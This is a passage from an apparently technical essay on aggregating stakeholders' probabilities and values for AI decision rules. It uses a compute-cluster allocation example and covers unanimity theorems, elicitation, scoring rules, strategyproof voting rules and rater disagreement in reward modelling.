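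Dropping the sure-thing principle makes matters worse, because it may be impossible to combine the preferences of people who violate it even if they have the same beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben both think the chance that the chips arrive on time could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and both judge an option by its lowest expected utility over that range. Rule R is then worth only 2 to each of them. Both prefer a lottery with an even chance of a split or of no time for anybody, which is worth 3 to each. Yet rule R gives the two teams a total of 10 whether or not the chips are on time, while the lottery gives them an expected total of 6. Each leader fears a loss that would be the other's gain, so the uncertainty disappears when we add up their utilities.

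In *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2008) had already found this problem in a narrower class of rankings. They allowed preferences to depend on the state, so state-dependent utility does not remove the problem for groups whose members depart from expected utility.

The sure-thing principle returns even though it is not assumed. Each option gives the group a grid of utilities, with a row for each person and a column for each state. Unanimity lets the group work along the rows, finding what the option is worth to Ana and to Ben and then combining the two values. Statewise dominance lets it also work down the columns, judging the outcome in each state and then combining the states. Apart from changes of scale, only a sum with a separate term for each cell allows both, an insight Zuber credits to Charles Blackorby, David Donaldson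 and Mongin. Such a sum adds across states, so it satisfies the sure-thing principle.

Some authors would also give up statewise dominance, often for fairness. The group could then prefer tossing a coin for the time to either result of the toss. Zuber warns that such a group has trouble staying consistent over time. If the coin lands in favour of Ana's team, a system that still prefers a toss to giving her team the time would toss again.

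The state-dependent scores have the same weakness. They rank R above K, but they also rank a certain split above certainly giving everything to one team, by 12 to 10. If the chips arrive on time and the system adds up the leaders' utilities again with their new, shared certainty, the split will score higher than giving everything to Ana's team, and the new scores will favor abandoning R. To carry out the rule that both leaders chose, the system has to keep using the scores from before the delivery.

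### Leaving some options unranked

The group may not need to be able to compare every pair of options. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) describes each person by a utility function and the set of probability distributions the person considers plausible. The person ranks option f at least as high as option g if f has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution in the set. If which option has the higher expected utility depends on the distribution, the person doesn't rank the two. This model is due to the economist Truman Bewley, and it reduces to expected utility when the set contains only one distribution.

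"Robust Social Decisions" (Danan et al., 2016) proves that, if the members' utilities are independent, the group respects unanimity exactly when two conditions hold. The group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights, and its set of probabilities must lie inside the set of every member with a positive weight. The paper's example is the chance that the world warms by 4°C under a European climate policy. If the French government considers any chance from 10% to 50% plausible and the British government any chance from 40% to 60%, the European Commission can use only chances from 40% to 50%. If the French range were 10% to 30%, the two ranges would not overlap, and the Commission would have to give one government no weight.

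Suppose Ana thinks the chance that the chips arrive on time could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and Ben thinks it could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Each then expects between 4 and 9 from rule R and 6 from rule K. Neither has a definite preference, so unanimity no longer requires R. With equal weights, the group can choose K without overruling anybody. It can use any set of probabilities between 40% and 60%, including a single figure such as 50%.

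The bet from the previous section that matters only to Ana shows why the group's set of probabilities can't extend outside her range. The bet leads to the split, worth 6 to her, if the chips are on time, and to the draw that favours Ben's team, worth 4, if they are late. At a 40% chance that the chips are on time, the bet is worth 4.8 to Ana, and it is worth more at every higher chance in her range. She therefore prefers it to a lottery over the split and the draw that is worth 4.7 to her, while Ben is indifferent. If the group's set included 30%, the bet would be worth only 4.6 to Ana at that probability, so the group could not rank it at least as high as the lottery, which would violate unanimity.

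The theorem gives a lot of power to people who claim to know the exact probability. If Ana's set contains only 50% and she has any weight, the group must also use exactly 50%, however wide Ben's range is. Letting the group be undecided doesn't help if every member has a single precise distribution. Danan and colleagues show that a group that respects unanimity must then maximise expected utility, so the original impossibility applies. In the cluster as we first described it, with 80% and 20%, either Ana or Ben still has to be ignored.

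Oddly, the group's ranking has to become more definite as its members' probability ranges move apart, until the ranges no longer overlap. With ranges of 40% to 90% and 10% to 60%, the group can consider anything from 40% to 60% plausible. With ranges of 50% to 90% and 10% to 50%, it must settle on 50%. If the members move any further apart, no probability would let both of them count. People with different but compatible evidence may well have overlapping ranges, but a drafter shouldn't read a narrow overlap as a sign that the group knows much.

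The scheme also works for people who rank every pair of options, but cautiously, if the group follows them only on comparisons that hold under every distribution they consider plausible. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) adopts this restriction and again finds that the group's probabilities must lie in the intersection of some of the members' sets. An AI system still needs a rule for choosing between options that the group's ranking leaves uncompared, which the section on working with a range of probabilities discusses.

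### Confidence that comes in degrees

Nakamura (2026) proves in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* that replacing a range of plausible probabilities with confidence that falls off gradually makes agreement harder. The change seems natural because a range has sharp cutoffs. Ana may consider 41% plausible and 39% not, although she could hardly defend the difference.

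In his model, which José Heleno Faro introduced, each person attaches a number c(p) to every distribution p. The person ranks f at least as high as g if

p(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + … + p(sₖ)u(f(sₖ)) + c(p) ≥ p(s₁)u(g(s₁)) + … + p(sₖ)u(g(sₖ))

for every p. The number c(p) is the amount by which f may fall short of g under p without losing its place. A distribution with a large c(p) is therefore implausible and can rarely overturn a ranking. The most plausible distributions have c(p) = 0, and at least one distribution must be of this kind, since otherwise a person could rank an option at least as high as one that was slightly better in every state. If c(p) is either zero or infinite for each distribution, the model reduces to a set with sharp edges.

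Nakamura assumes that the members' utilities are independent and that the group ranks f at least as high as g whenever every member does. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs, with weights αᵢ that are zero or positive, and its own allowance c₀ must satisfy

c₀(p) ≥ αᵢcᵢ(p) for every member i and every distribution p.

Because c₀ has to be zero for some distribution, cᵢ must be zero there too for every member with a positive weight. So unless all members share a most plausible distribution, the group has to give at least one of them zero weight.

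The proof constructs a bet from a gap between two graphs. Suppose Ana finds a 60% chance of punctual chips most plausible and her allowance is c(p) = 10(p − 0.6)², where p is that chance. At 50%, her allowance is 0.1. Let her weight be 1, and suppose the group finds 50% most plausible, so its allowance there is zero. Ana's allowance plotted against p is a bowl-shaped curve, and the group's zero at 50% is a point below it. The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees that a flat surface can pass between a closed convex set, such as the region above this curve, and any point outside it. With two states the surface is a straight line, and the line 0.575 − p works. It touches Ana's curve at 55%, never rises above it, and is 0.075 above the group's point at 50%.

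Each straight line on this graph represents a bet, whose expected value changes by the same amount with each percentage point. In the bet for this line, Ana gains 0.425 if the chips are on time and loses 0.575 if they are late. Its expected value to her is p − 0.575, and any expected loss is within her allowance, so she ranks the bet at least as high as not betting. Lotteries over the split and the draw can provide these gains and losses while leaving Ben with 6 in every case, so he is indifferent. Unanimity then requires the group to rank the bet at least as high as not betting. But at 50% the bet has an expected loss of 0.075, so a group with no allowance there would rank it below not betting. The group's allowance at 50% therefore can't be zero.

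The same argument excludes every figure except 60%. If Ben finds 40% most plausible and also has weight, a similar bet excludes every figure except 40%, so the group's allowance cannot be zero at any figure. This does not depend on the distance between 60% and 40%, so it also holds for 51% and 49%. If Ana and Ben instead had ranges of 41% to 61% and 39% to 59%, they would share every figure from 41% to 59%.

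Nakamura connects this result with earlier work on financial markets. When the total to be shared is certain, traders with a related kind of preference can reach an efficient allocation without betting against each other if and only if they share a most plausible distribution. Rule R is such a bet between Ana and Ben. Nakamura's proof is different, but in both cases people who differ slightly about what is most plausible can find a bet that both would accept.

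Rankings based on graded confidence can violate both transitivity and independence. If the group insists on either axiom, it must return to a set that each distribution is either in or out of, and that set may contain only distributions that every member with a positive weight finds most plausible. Meeting the theorem's inequality does not guarantee unanimity either. In one of Nakamura's examples, two people with the same utilities and the same allowances are indifferent between two options, but the group is not, because its allowance is only half as large as theirs.

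### What a small disagreement costs

The checklist in the previous section estimated what Ana and Ben can lose when the group overrules them both. The group can also lose by following their unanimous preference, and this loss also shrinks as their disagreement shrinks. Suppose the group weights Ana and Ben equally and, as before, a compromise worth c to each of them replaces the split. At probabilities of 80% and 20%, both expect 8 from rule R, so both prefer R to any compromise worth less than 8. But R gives the two teams an average utility of exactly 5, whichever leader is right about the chips. If the compromise is worth 7.9, the group loses 2.9 units of average utility by choosing R, and the loss approaches 3 as c approaches 8. At probabilities of 51% and 49%, each leader expects only 5.1 from R, so the group loses at most 0.1 by following their unanimous preference for R.

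| Ana's and Ben's probabilities | Each expects from R | Compromises on which unanimity and average utility conflict | Limit of the cost in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 8 | Worth between 5 and 8 | 3 |
| 51% and 49% | 5.1 | Worth between 5 and 5.1 | 0.1 |

If the group overrules both leaders instead, each loses 8 − c by their own estimate in the first case and 5.1 − c in the second. For any compromise, this loss and the loss from following unanimity, c − 5, add up to the figure in the last column. A group with equal weights can choose which loss to bear, but it can't reduce their sum.

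The dictator appears in both cases because the weight one person needs depends only on how far the compromise lies along the range of conflict. By the calculation in the previous section, one leader needs a weight of more than 75% when the compromise lies halfway along, at 6.5 in the first case and 5.05 in the second. Moving the probabilities closer together shortens the range but does not change the weight needed at the same relative position, so the theorems apply even to a disagreement of two percentage points.

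When the disagreement is that small, it is perhaps best to keep expected utility and equal weights and accept that the group will occasionally overrule its members. But the limit of 0.1 on a scale of 10 applies to one decision, and the losses could add up in a system that makes many such decisions.

A larger disagreement is harder to accommodate. State-dependent scores always allow the group to follow both leaders, but they leave it without a probability of its own and favor whoever guesses right. Ranges of probabilities avoid this if they overlap, but then the group can't rank some options. Giving up the sure-thing principle doesn't help unless the group also gives up statewise dominance, and few people would trust a system that knowingly chose an option with a worse outcome in every state.

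## Collecting stakeholders' probabilities and values separately

The calculations so far have taken Ana's and Ben's probabilities and utilities as known. A drafter usually starts with less, often just a record of which options people prefer. Those preferences combine probabilities and utilities, which the test requires separately.

Suppose the drafter asks both team leaders to choose between rules R and K, and both choose R. Ana values the three outcomes at 10, 0 and 6, so she prefers R whenever she puts the chance of punctual chips above 60%. Ben values them at 0, 10 and 6, so he prefers R whenever he puts that chance below 40%. They choose the same rule despite having opposite beliefs and values. Asking how strongly they prefer R wouldn't reveal the difference, since each would report an expected utility of 8 for R and 6 for K.

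The difference matters when new information arrives. If the supplier confirms the shipment and both leaders raise their estimates to 90%, rule R is worth 9 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Ana still prefers R, but Ben now prefers K. A system that had stored only their original choice of R would have no basis for revising it.

*Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson 2023) explains that the two kinds of disagreement also call for different treatment. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, an AI system deciding for them should treat their opinions as evidence, perhaps settling on a 50% chance that it is open. If the system knows that the cinema is closed, it can ignore Alice's opinion. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, they need a fair compromise, because neither holiday is the correct one. Robinson adds a third kind, moral disagreement,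 where people disagree about what is right and, she assumes, one of them is mistaken. It is less clear whether the system should treat moral opinions as evidence, look for a compromise or apply a moral theory. If Ana believes that her team's medical research has a stronger moral claim on the cluster, a drafter who simply records her utilities treats that belief as a preference.

### Why choices alone do not fix probabilities

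Asking Ana to make more choices can reveal her probabilities only if the drafter assumes that each outcome is worth the same to her in every state. Savage's theorem relies on this assumption to derive exactly one probability distribution from a complete set of preferences between options.

Without this assumption, let u(x, s) be the value of outcome x in state s. State s then contributes p(s)u(x, s) to the expected utility of an option that gives x there. Take any other distribution q that gives every state a positive probability, and define

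v(x, s) = p(s)u(x, s)/q(s).

Since q(s)v(x, s) equals p(s)u(x, s), the two descriptions give every option the same expected utility, so we cannot distinguish them by observing choices between options.

Ana's choices fit an 80% probability that the chips arrive on time, with utilities of 10, 0 and 6 in both states. They fit equally well with a probability of 50% and utilities of 16, 0 and 9.6 if the chips are on time and 4, 0 and 2.4 if they are late. In the second description, she thinks the chips are as likely to be late as on time, but cares four times as much about the cluster's time when they are on time. Her choices alone therefore have the same ambiguity that the previous section found in the group's ranking once its utilities could vary with the state.

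Savage's axioms P3 and P4 don't exclude the second description, because they restrict only Ana's choices, and her choices are the same under both descriptions. To say that her probability is 80%, we have to assume that her utilities are constant, and nothing in her behaviour shows this.

In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane pressed this objection, illustrating it with bets in different currencies. For a similar case with the cluster, suppose Ben really thinks the chips are as likely to be late as on time. An hour of computing is worth $10 to him if they are on time, when computing is plentiful, and $40 if they are late. In bets for hours, he will give up four hours if the chips are on time to get one hour if they are late, so he seems 80% sure that they will be late. In bets for dollars, he will trade one for one, so he seems to think the probability is 50%. Someone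 who saw only Ben's choices could settle on 80%, by assuming that an hour is always worth the same to him and that a dollar is worth three quarters less when the chips are late. We would more naturally assume that the dollar's value is constant and the hour's changes.

Economists have responded by drawing on more than people's choices. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that the probabilities in such a representation are not unique, but offer a separate economic reason for selecting one distribution as the person's own. Another method, which Mongin applied to groups, is to ask people what they would choose if they held other probabilities. The easiest method for a drafter is to ask Ana in words how likely she thinks the chips are to be on time. Her answer may be careless or dishonest, but it provides information that her choices could not.

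### What a single comparison of two outputs records

The same gap appears when a rater compares two outputs of an AI system. Suppose a researcher asks an assistant whether to start a two-week job on the cluster tonight. One answer recommends starting, and the other recommends waiting. The job will finish if the chips arrive on time and crash otherwise.

The first rater thinks the chips have a 90% chance of being on time and values a finished job at 10, a crash at −40 and waiting at 0. Starting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 to this rater. The second rater gives the chips a 50% chance and values a finished job at 10 and a crash and waiting at 0, so starting is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to this rater too. Both raters prefer the first answer by the same margin.

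Developers who train reward models commonly assume that a rater chooses the first of two outputs with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between the scores the rater would give them. Even if each rater made this comparison hundreds of times, developers could learn only d from how often the rater chose each output, and d is 5 for both raters. Yet if each rater learned that the chips would be late, the first would strongly prefer the advice to wait and the second would be indifferent. The first rater's choice also depends on a forecast about a supplier, and the reward model's scores will include that forecast as if it were part of what makes an answer good.

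When people label the same output differently, their disagreement may also reflect both different values and different probability judgments. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, trace such disagreements to differences in interpretation, cultural norms, experience and expertise. Domain experts and online workers, for example, often disagree about what counts as hate speech. A developer who takes a majority vote removes the minority's labels without finding out whether the minority had different values or knew something the majority did not. If the dataset reports only the combined label, its users cannot see that anyone disagreed.

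Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that, contrary to a common assumption, disagreement deserves attention even in tasks with a correct answer, because the dissenters may be the best informed. Among other changes, they recommend that people exchange justifications along with their judgments. In the example of the two-week job, one rater would write that the chips will almost certainly be on time, and the other that a crash would not matter, and a developer could treat the two comments differently. Some justifications, however, combine a prediction with a value judgment. Someone who calls a message threatening is both predicting its effects and condemning it.

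Their proposal is a framework for making decisions about disagreement, so a developer can't use it to measure how much of the disagreement in a particular dataset is factual. The developer could find out for a small sample by giving raters the missing fact and asking them to compare the same outputs again. Raters who change their minds had been relying at least partly on a probability judgment.

### Share the evidence first

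The procedure for a group of known stakeholders follows the same logic. They first share their evidence, then state their probabilities, and then their values. Sharing evidence first can resolve some disagreements and remove preferences that depended on them.

Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 50%. Ana then sees a report from the factory, and Ben sees one from the shipping company. Each report is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Ana's is favourable and Ben's is not, so she moves to 80% and he moves to 20%, the figures used so far. If they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other read. The reports cancel out, and both return to 50%. They both preferred rule R only because they had not shared this information. At 50%, rule R is worth 5 to each of them and rule K is worth 6.

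Aumann's 1976 theorem, mentioned in the checklist, covers such cases in general. If people started from the same probabilities, updated them correctly, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities, then those current probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the probabilities, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

The proof divides the possible situations into cells, once for Ana and once for Ben. Each of them knows which of their own cells contains the actual situation, but can't distinguish the situations within it. Let M be the smallest set that contains the actual situation and can be built entirely from Ana's whole cells and also entirely from Ben's. If it is common knowledge that Ana puts the chance of punctual chips at some figure, she must give that figure in every one of her cells in M, since otherwise somebody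 could not rule out that she thought something else. The shared starting probability of punctual chips, given M, is an average over these cells, so it equals Ana's figure. The same argument with Ben's cells shows that it also equals Ben's figure, so the two figures must be the same.

The theorem relies heavily on the shared starting point, which has to include beliefs about the reliability of every source as well as about the chips. Suppose both leaders start at 50% and read the same message from the supplier that everything is on schedule. Ana thinks the supplier sends such messages 80% of the time when it is on schedule and 20% of the time when it isn't. Ben thinks suppliers reassure their customers mainly when they are in trouble, so he reverses these figures. By Bayes' rule, Ana moves to 80% and Ben to 20%. After a second message, which both treat as independent of the first, they are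 at 94% and 6%. Each new message widens their disagreement, even though they have shared all their evidence and neither has made a mistake.

Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, give the example of two people who hear the same source speak about climate change, one of whom trusts it while the other expects it to mislead. They distinguish the distance between two people's judgments from differences in how the two represent the subject. Early astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe and those who put the sun there both observed that the stars look the same size all year. The first group explained this by holding that the stars were always equally far from the earth, and the second by holding that they were so distant that the earth's movement made no visible difference. More such observations could not settle the matter, but observations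 of Venus could.

In the cluster example, a list of the supplier's earlier messages, with the dates the goods actually arrived, plays the role of Venus. The list bears on why Ana and Ben read the messages differently. A third reassuring message would only widen the gap between them.

Agreement can also be misleading. Oktar and colleagues note that the two models of the universe made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky. Two stakeholders who both say 70% may likewise have unrelated reasons and react in opposite ways to the same news, so a drafter should ask for their reasons even when the numbers match.

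### How far people move after a long discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an attempt to resolve a large disagreement about the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) and two experts in the field, while the concerned participants were all experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

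The median probability went from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and from 25% to 20% among concerned participants, though many participants did not attribute their changes of mind to the arguments.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much either. The participants looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their forecasts the most. Most of these would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of opponents. The two groups also had mostly different cruxes.

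Despite their different headline figures, the groups gave similar answers to some other questions. Both thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform people in almost all economically relevant areas by 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. But the sceptics expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045.

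The institute traces much of the remaining gap to different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. This resembles the case of the supplier's messages, where people interpret the same evidence through different models of how the world works.

The study is small, and it probably understates how much ordinary colleagues would converge, because the institute chose participants for their strong disagreement. The figures date from 2023 and don't show what the participants believe today. Still, they suggest that a drafter shouldn't expect a few meetings to produce a single probability.

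*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives more recent figures, from the April and May 2026 wave of a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Respondents estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Experts also disagree with one another about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. Among those who had also answered in 2025, 53% thought AI was most likely to be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, up from 38% in 2025.

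Some ranges in such a survey reflect a typical expert's own uncertainty rather than disagreement among experts. The survey defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outdoes top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a limited cost. If it arrives before 2100, the experts' median date for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The range from 2039 to 2065 is best read as that kind of uncertainty, since it could be just as wide if every expert gave the same forecast.

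The survey also asked whether AI's overall impact on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive. Among superforecasters, 69.8% said it would be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. This question mixes probabilities with values, unlike the one about eight-hour tasks. A member of the public who gives a less positive answer than a superforecaster may expect the same changes but like them less, or may expect different changes. We can't tell which from the answer, just as we can't from the choice of rule R.

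### Then ask for probabilities and values

To avoid such mixtures, a drafter should ask for the probability of an event that anyone could later check. Ana and Ben could interpret "Will the chips be late?" differently, so a better question is "Will the new chips be installed and pass their tests by 1 March?" The event also has to be the one the drafter cares about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the survey panel, needed a correction over a question that asked panelists to predict other panelists' answers. A person's forecast of what colleagues will say can differ a good deal from their own opinion. Ana and Ben should therefore each write down their own probability privately, after sharing their evidence and before seeing each other's figures.

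The drafter should then ask about values, describing each outcome as certain. The method in the background section, which compares the split with a chance of getting all of the available time, works if the drafter also specifies the state. Ana answers once supposing that the chips have arrived on time and once supposing that they are late. Because she knows the state and the chances in each question, her opinion of the supplier can't affect her answers.

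These answers fix her utilities within each state but not their relative scale between the two states, which was the source of the identification problem. To find that scale, the drafter can ask Ana to imagine that a fair coin decides whether the chips arrive on time. The drafter then asks whether she would rather have all the computing time if the chips are on time and none if they are late, or the reverse. If she is indifferent, computing time matters equally to her in both states. The question is a little artificial, but ordinary choices can't replace it.

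The drafter can then check Ana's numbers against her actual preferences. If she reports 80% and utilities of 10, 0 and 6, she should prefer R to K. If she prefers K, perhaps her real probability is below 60%, or the split is worth more than 8 to her, or she misunderstood one of the rules. Asking her again is better than adjusting a number until it fits.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Ana may also have a reason to lie. A proper scoring rule removes this reason if she won't be affected by what the group does with her answer. Such a rule bases a person's payment on the probability they state and what then happens, so that their expected payment is highest when they state what they believe.

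The quadratic rule is a common example. Ana reports a probability r that the chips will be on time, and receives a reward of 1 minus a penalty. The penalty is (1 − r)² if they are on time and r² if they are late. If her real probability is p, she expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

She can't change the first term on the right, and she minimizes the second by reporting r = p. At p = 0.8, her expected penalty is 0.16 if she reports 80%, 0.20 if she reports 100%, and 0.25 if she reports 50%. The squares are essential because if the penalty were simply 1 − r or r, Ana's expected penalty would be 0.32 for reporting 80% and only 0.20 for reporting 100%, which would encourage her to exaggerate.

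The reward must also be worth the same whether or not the chips are on time. Suppose the drafter pays Ben in computing hours, which are worth four times as much to him when the chips are late. If he thinks the chance of punctual chips is 50%, he does best by reporting 20%. This is the identification problem again, because the rule yields the same figure as his bets in hours.

Bahel (2024), in *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences*, points out that scoring rules were designed for experts who have no stake in the events they forecast. Stakeholders care about both those events and the group's decision. Suppose the system has to choose between Ana's long job, which will finish only if the chips are on time, and some of Ben's short jobs. It averages Ana's and Ben's reported probabilities that the chips will be on time, and runs Ana's job if the average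 is at least 60%. Ana values her finished job at 10 and any other outcome at 0.

If both leaders are honest, the average is 50% and Ben's jobs run. If Ana reports 100%, the average is 60% and her job runs, which she expects to be worth 8 to her. She expects to lose (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 of the reward by lying. To deter her, the full reward would have to be worth at least 200 on her scale, twenty times the value of the finished job. With a threshold of 51%, she would need to report only 82%, and deterring that smaller lie would take a full reward worth at least 20,000. Ben can also lie. If he expects Ana to report 100%, he can bring the average back below 60% by reporting 19%.

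Scoring rules can't deter lies about values, because no later event will show what a split was worth to Ana. If the system chooses between R and K by adding the two leaders' utilities, Ana can switch its choice from K to R by claiming that the split is worth only 3 to her. By her own probabilities, this raises her expected utility from 6 to 8.

### Rules that nobody can gain by deceiving

The drafter could instead look for a decision rule that gives nobody a reason to lie, without using payments. Everyone reports their probabilities and utilities, and the rule selects an option. The rule is strategyproof if nobody can raise their own expected utility by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2020) describes all the strategyproof rules that also select an option whenever it is everyone's favourite among all the options. This second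 condition is much weaker than the unanimity principle, which applies to every pair of options.

They prove that, with at least three outcomes, such a rule must choose someone's favourite outcome in each state. The reported probabilities can affect whose favourite it chooses in which state, but the reported utilities can't. In any one state, the result depends on the preferences of at most two people.

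These rules therefore cannot select a compromise that is nobody's favourite. In Bahel and Sprumont's example, Ann and Bob are choosing a site for an airport. Each values their own favourite site at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a third site at 0.99. No strategyproof rule of this kind can select the third site in any state. In the cluster example, the split is also nobody's favourite, so these rules exclude it however good it is. This is because a rule that responded to how much people value a compromise would reward them for understating that value, as Ana did when she claimed that the split was worth 3.

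Some of these rules still make use of differences in probabilities. One of them provisionally gives Ana's team the time if the chips are late and Ben's team the time if they are on time. The leaders swap states if Ana reports that the chips are more likely to be on time than late and Ben reports the opposite. Neither gains by lying, because an honest report either helps them get the state they consider more likely or has no effect. If Ana gives the chips an 80% chance of being on time and Ben gives them 20%, the leaders swap, which produces rule R and raises each leader's expected utility from 2 to 8. This strategyproof rule therefore leads the group to the bet that both leaders expect to win, and it could never have chosen rule K, which gives the higher total in both states.

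These rules also violate the unanimity principle. If the compromise were worth 9.9 to each leader, both would prefer it to R, but the rule would still select R. Bahel and Sprumont show that if a strategyproof rule never selects an option when everyone prefers another, one person's favourite option always wins. Unlike the theorems of Mongin and of Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish, this result doesn't require the group's ranking to be an expected utility. A drafter who gives up that requirement therefore still can't have a rule that respects unanimity and prevents anyone from gaining by lying, unless one person dictates the choice.

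The rule can use even less information if the available outcomes differ between states. If late chips made a different set of outcomes possible, letting Ana and Ben exchange states would create new opportunities to lie, so the rule would have to ignore their probabilities altogether.

The rule for exchanging states also treats Ana and Ben differently, because it initially gives them different states. Bahel reports that no strategyproof rule can treat everyone alike and always select everyone's favourite option. He therefore applies the requirement to select everyone's favourite only to outcomes that the rule might select in each state. Each remaining rule fixes in advance either one outcome or a pair of outcomes for each state.

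In Bahel's example, ten friends are planning a day out in sunny or cloudy weather, and the rule considers only the beach and an amusement park. If at least seven prefer the beach, they go there in either weather, and if at most three do, they go to the park. Otherwise they vote on whether to go to the beach if it is cloudy and the park if it is sunny, or the other way round. Friends who prefer the beach will vote to go there in the weather they think more likely, so the friends' probabilities affect the result, and nobody gains by lying. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the two outcomes beforehand. A drafter for the cluster could include the split as one of them, but would have to leave out either "all to Ana" or "all to Ben" in each state.

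A drafter who finds this too restrictive can accept a weaker guarantee, that honesty is best on average given what each person expects others to report. Bahel and Sprumont mention schemes that achieve this by linking many decisions, for example by limiting how often each person can claim that a decision matters a great deal. A system that allots computing time every few minutes makes enough decisions for such a scheme. But the designer needs statistics about what people usually want, and for a new cluster these would have to come from the people who have a reason to misreport.

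## Deciding which unanimous preferences the group must respect

A drafter who has collected probabilities and utilities separately can see that Ana and Ben prefer rule R for opposite reasons. The unanimity principle still requires the group to prefer R. If the drafter could justify setting such agreements aside, the group might keep an expected-utility ranking that gives weight to both leaders.

### Agreement without shared reasons

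*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), written in 1997, gives an influential argument for setting some unanimous preferences aside. Mongin starts from the claim that whoever ranks options for a group needs reasons for the ranking. He argues that the fact that somebody prefers one option to another isn't such a reason, because the preference may reflect a mere taste or overlook important consequences. He also holds that the person ranking the options may use only the members' preferences and the members' own reasons for them.

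If the members prefer an option for the same reasons, the group can adopt those reasons along with the preference. If their reasons conflict, a drafter who follows these rules has no way to choose between them, so the agreement neither binds the group nor counts against the option. In Mongin's view, the drafter may still choose what everyone prefers, but only by siding with some members' reasons against the others'.

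Mongin's example is a plan to build a bridge between a poor country with old crafts and farming traditions and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country support the bridge because they expect foreign goods and customs to end a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life and support the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people agree. He holds that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it.

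Nobody in this story is irrational, and such cases are common. Suppose Ana and Ben both think the chips will probably be on time, but Ana puts the chance at 60% and Ben at 55%. A computer draws a number from 1 to 100. Ana's team gets all the available time if the chips are on time and the number is 87 or less. Otherwise Ben's team gets it. Ana thinks her team has a 52.2% chance, and Ben thinks her team has a 47.85% chance, so both prefer this arrangement to one in which the teams swap places. Mongin shows that in Savage's theory, any difference in two people's probabilities produces infinitely many agreements of this kind, as long as the two rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order.

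*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a more drastic example. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel to the death, though either can still back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, a man expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel, so both prefer it to no duel. Yet their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. If they had similar beliefs about who would win, at least one of them would back down. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that anyone should stop it.

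### The case for following everyone anyway

Overriding a unanimous preference means choosing something that nobody in the group wants. If the system follows rule K, Ana and Ben each believe they are 2 units of utility worse off than with R. Both would vote to replace the specification, and it is hard to see how the ranking is theirs.

Overriding a unanimous preference can also seem paternalistic. Ana's opinion of the supplier is part of her judgment about how to run her team, and a drafter who overrides it seems to claim to know better, but usually knows less about the chips than either leader. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, complain that economists who study mistaken beliefs commonly assume a planner who knows the truth. They ask whose belief is wrong and which one a planner should use, and warn that "one cannot liberally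 overturn revealed beliefs". Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, adds that frequent intervention in voluntary trades could depress economic activity. People rarely assign the same probabilities to everything, so a rule that discounted every agreement between people with different probabilities would discount most agreements.

A drafter can reject R without an opinion about the supplier, which weakens the charge of paternalism. If the chance that the chips arrive on time is q, rule R is worth 10q to Ana and 10(1 − q) to Ben. These values add up to 10 whatever q is, so R can't be worth 8 to both. At least one leader must be overestimating it, and the drafter doesn't need to know which. With equal value weights, K also has the higher total whether or not the chips arrive on time. But if Ana's weight were more than one and a half times Ben's, the group would need a probability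 to compare the rules, so the drafter would have to take a position on the supplier.

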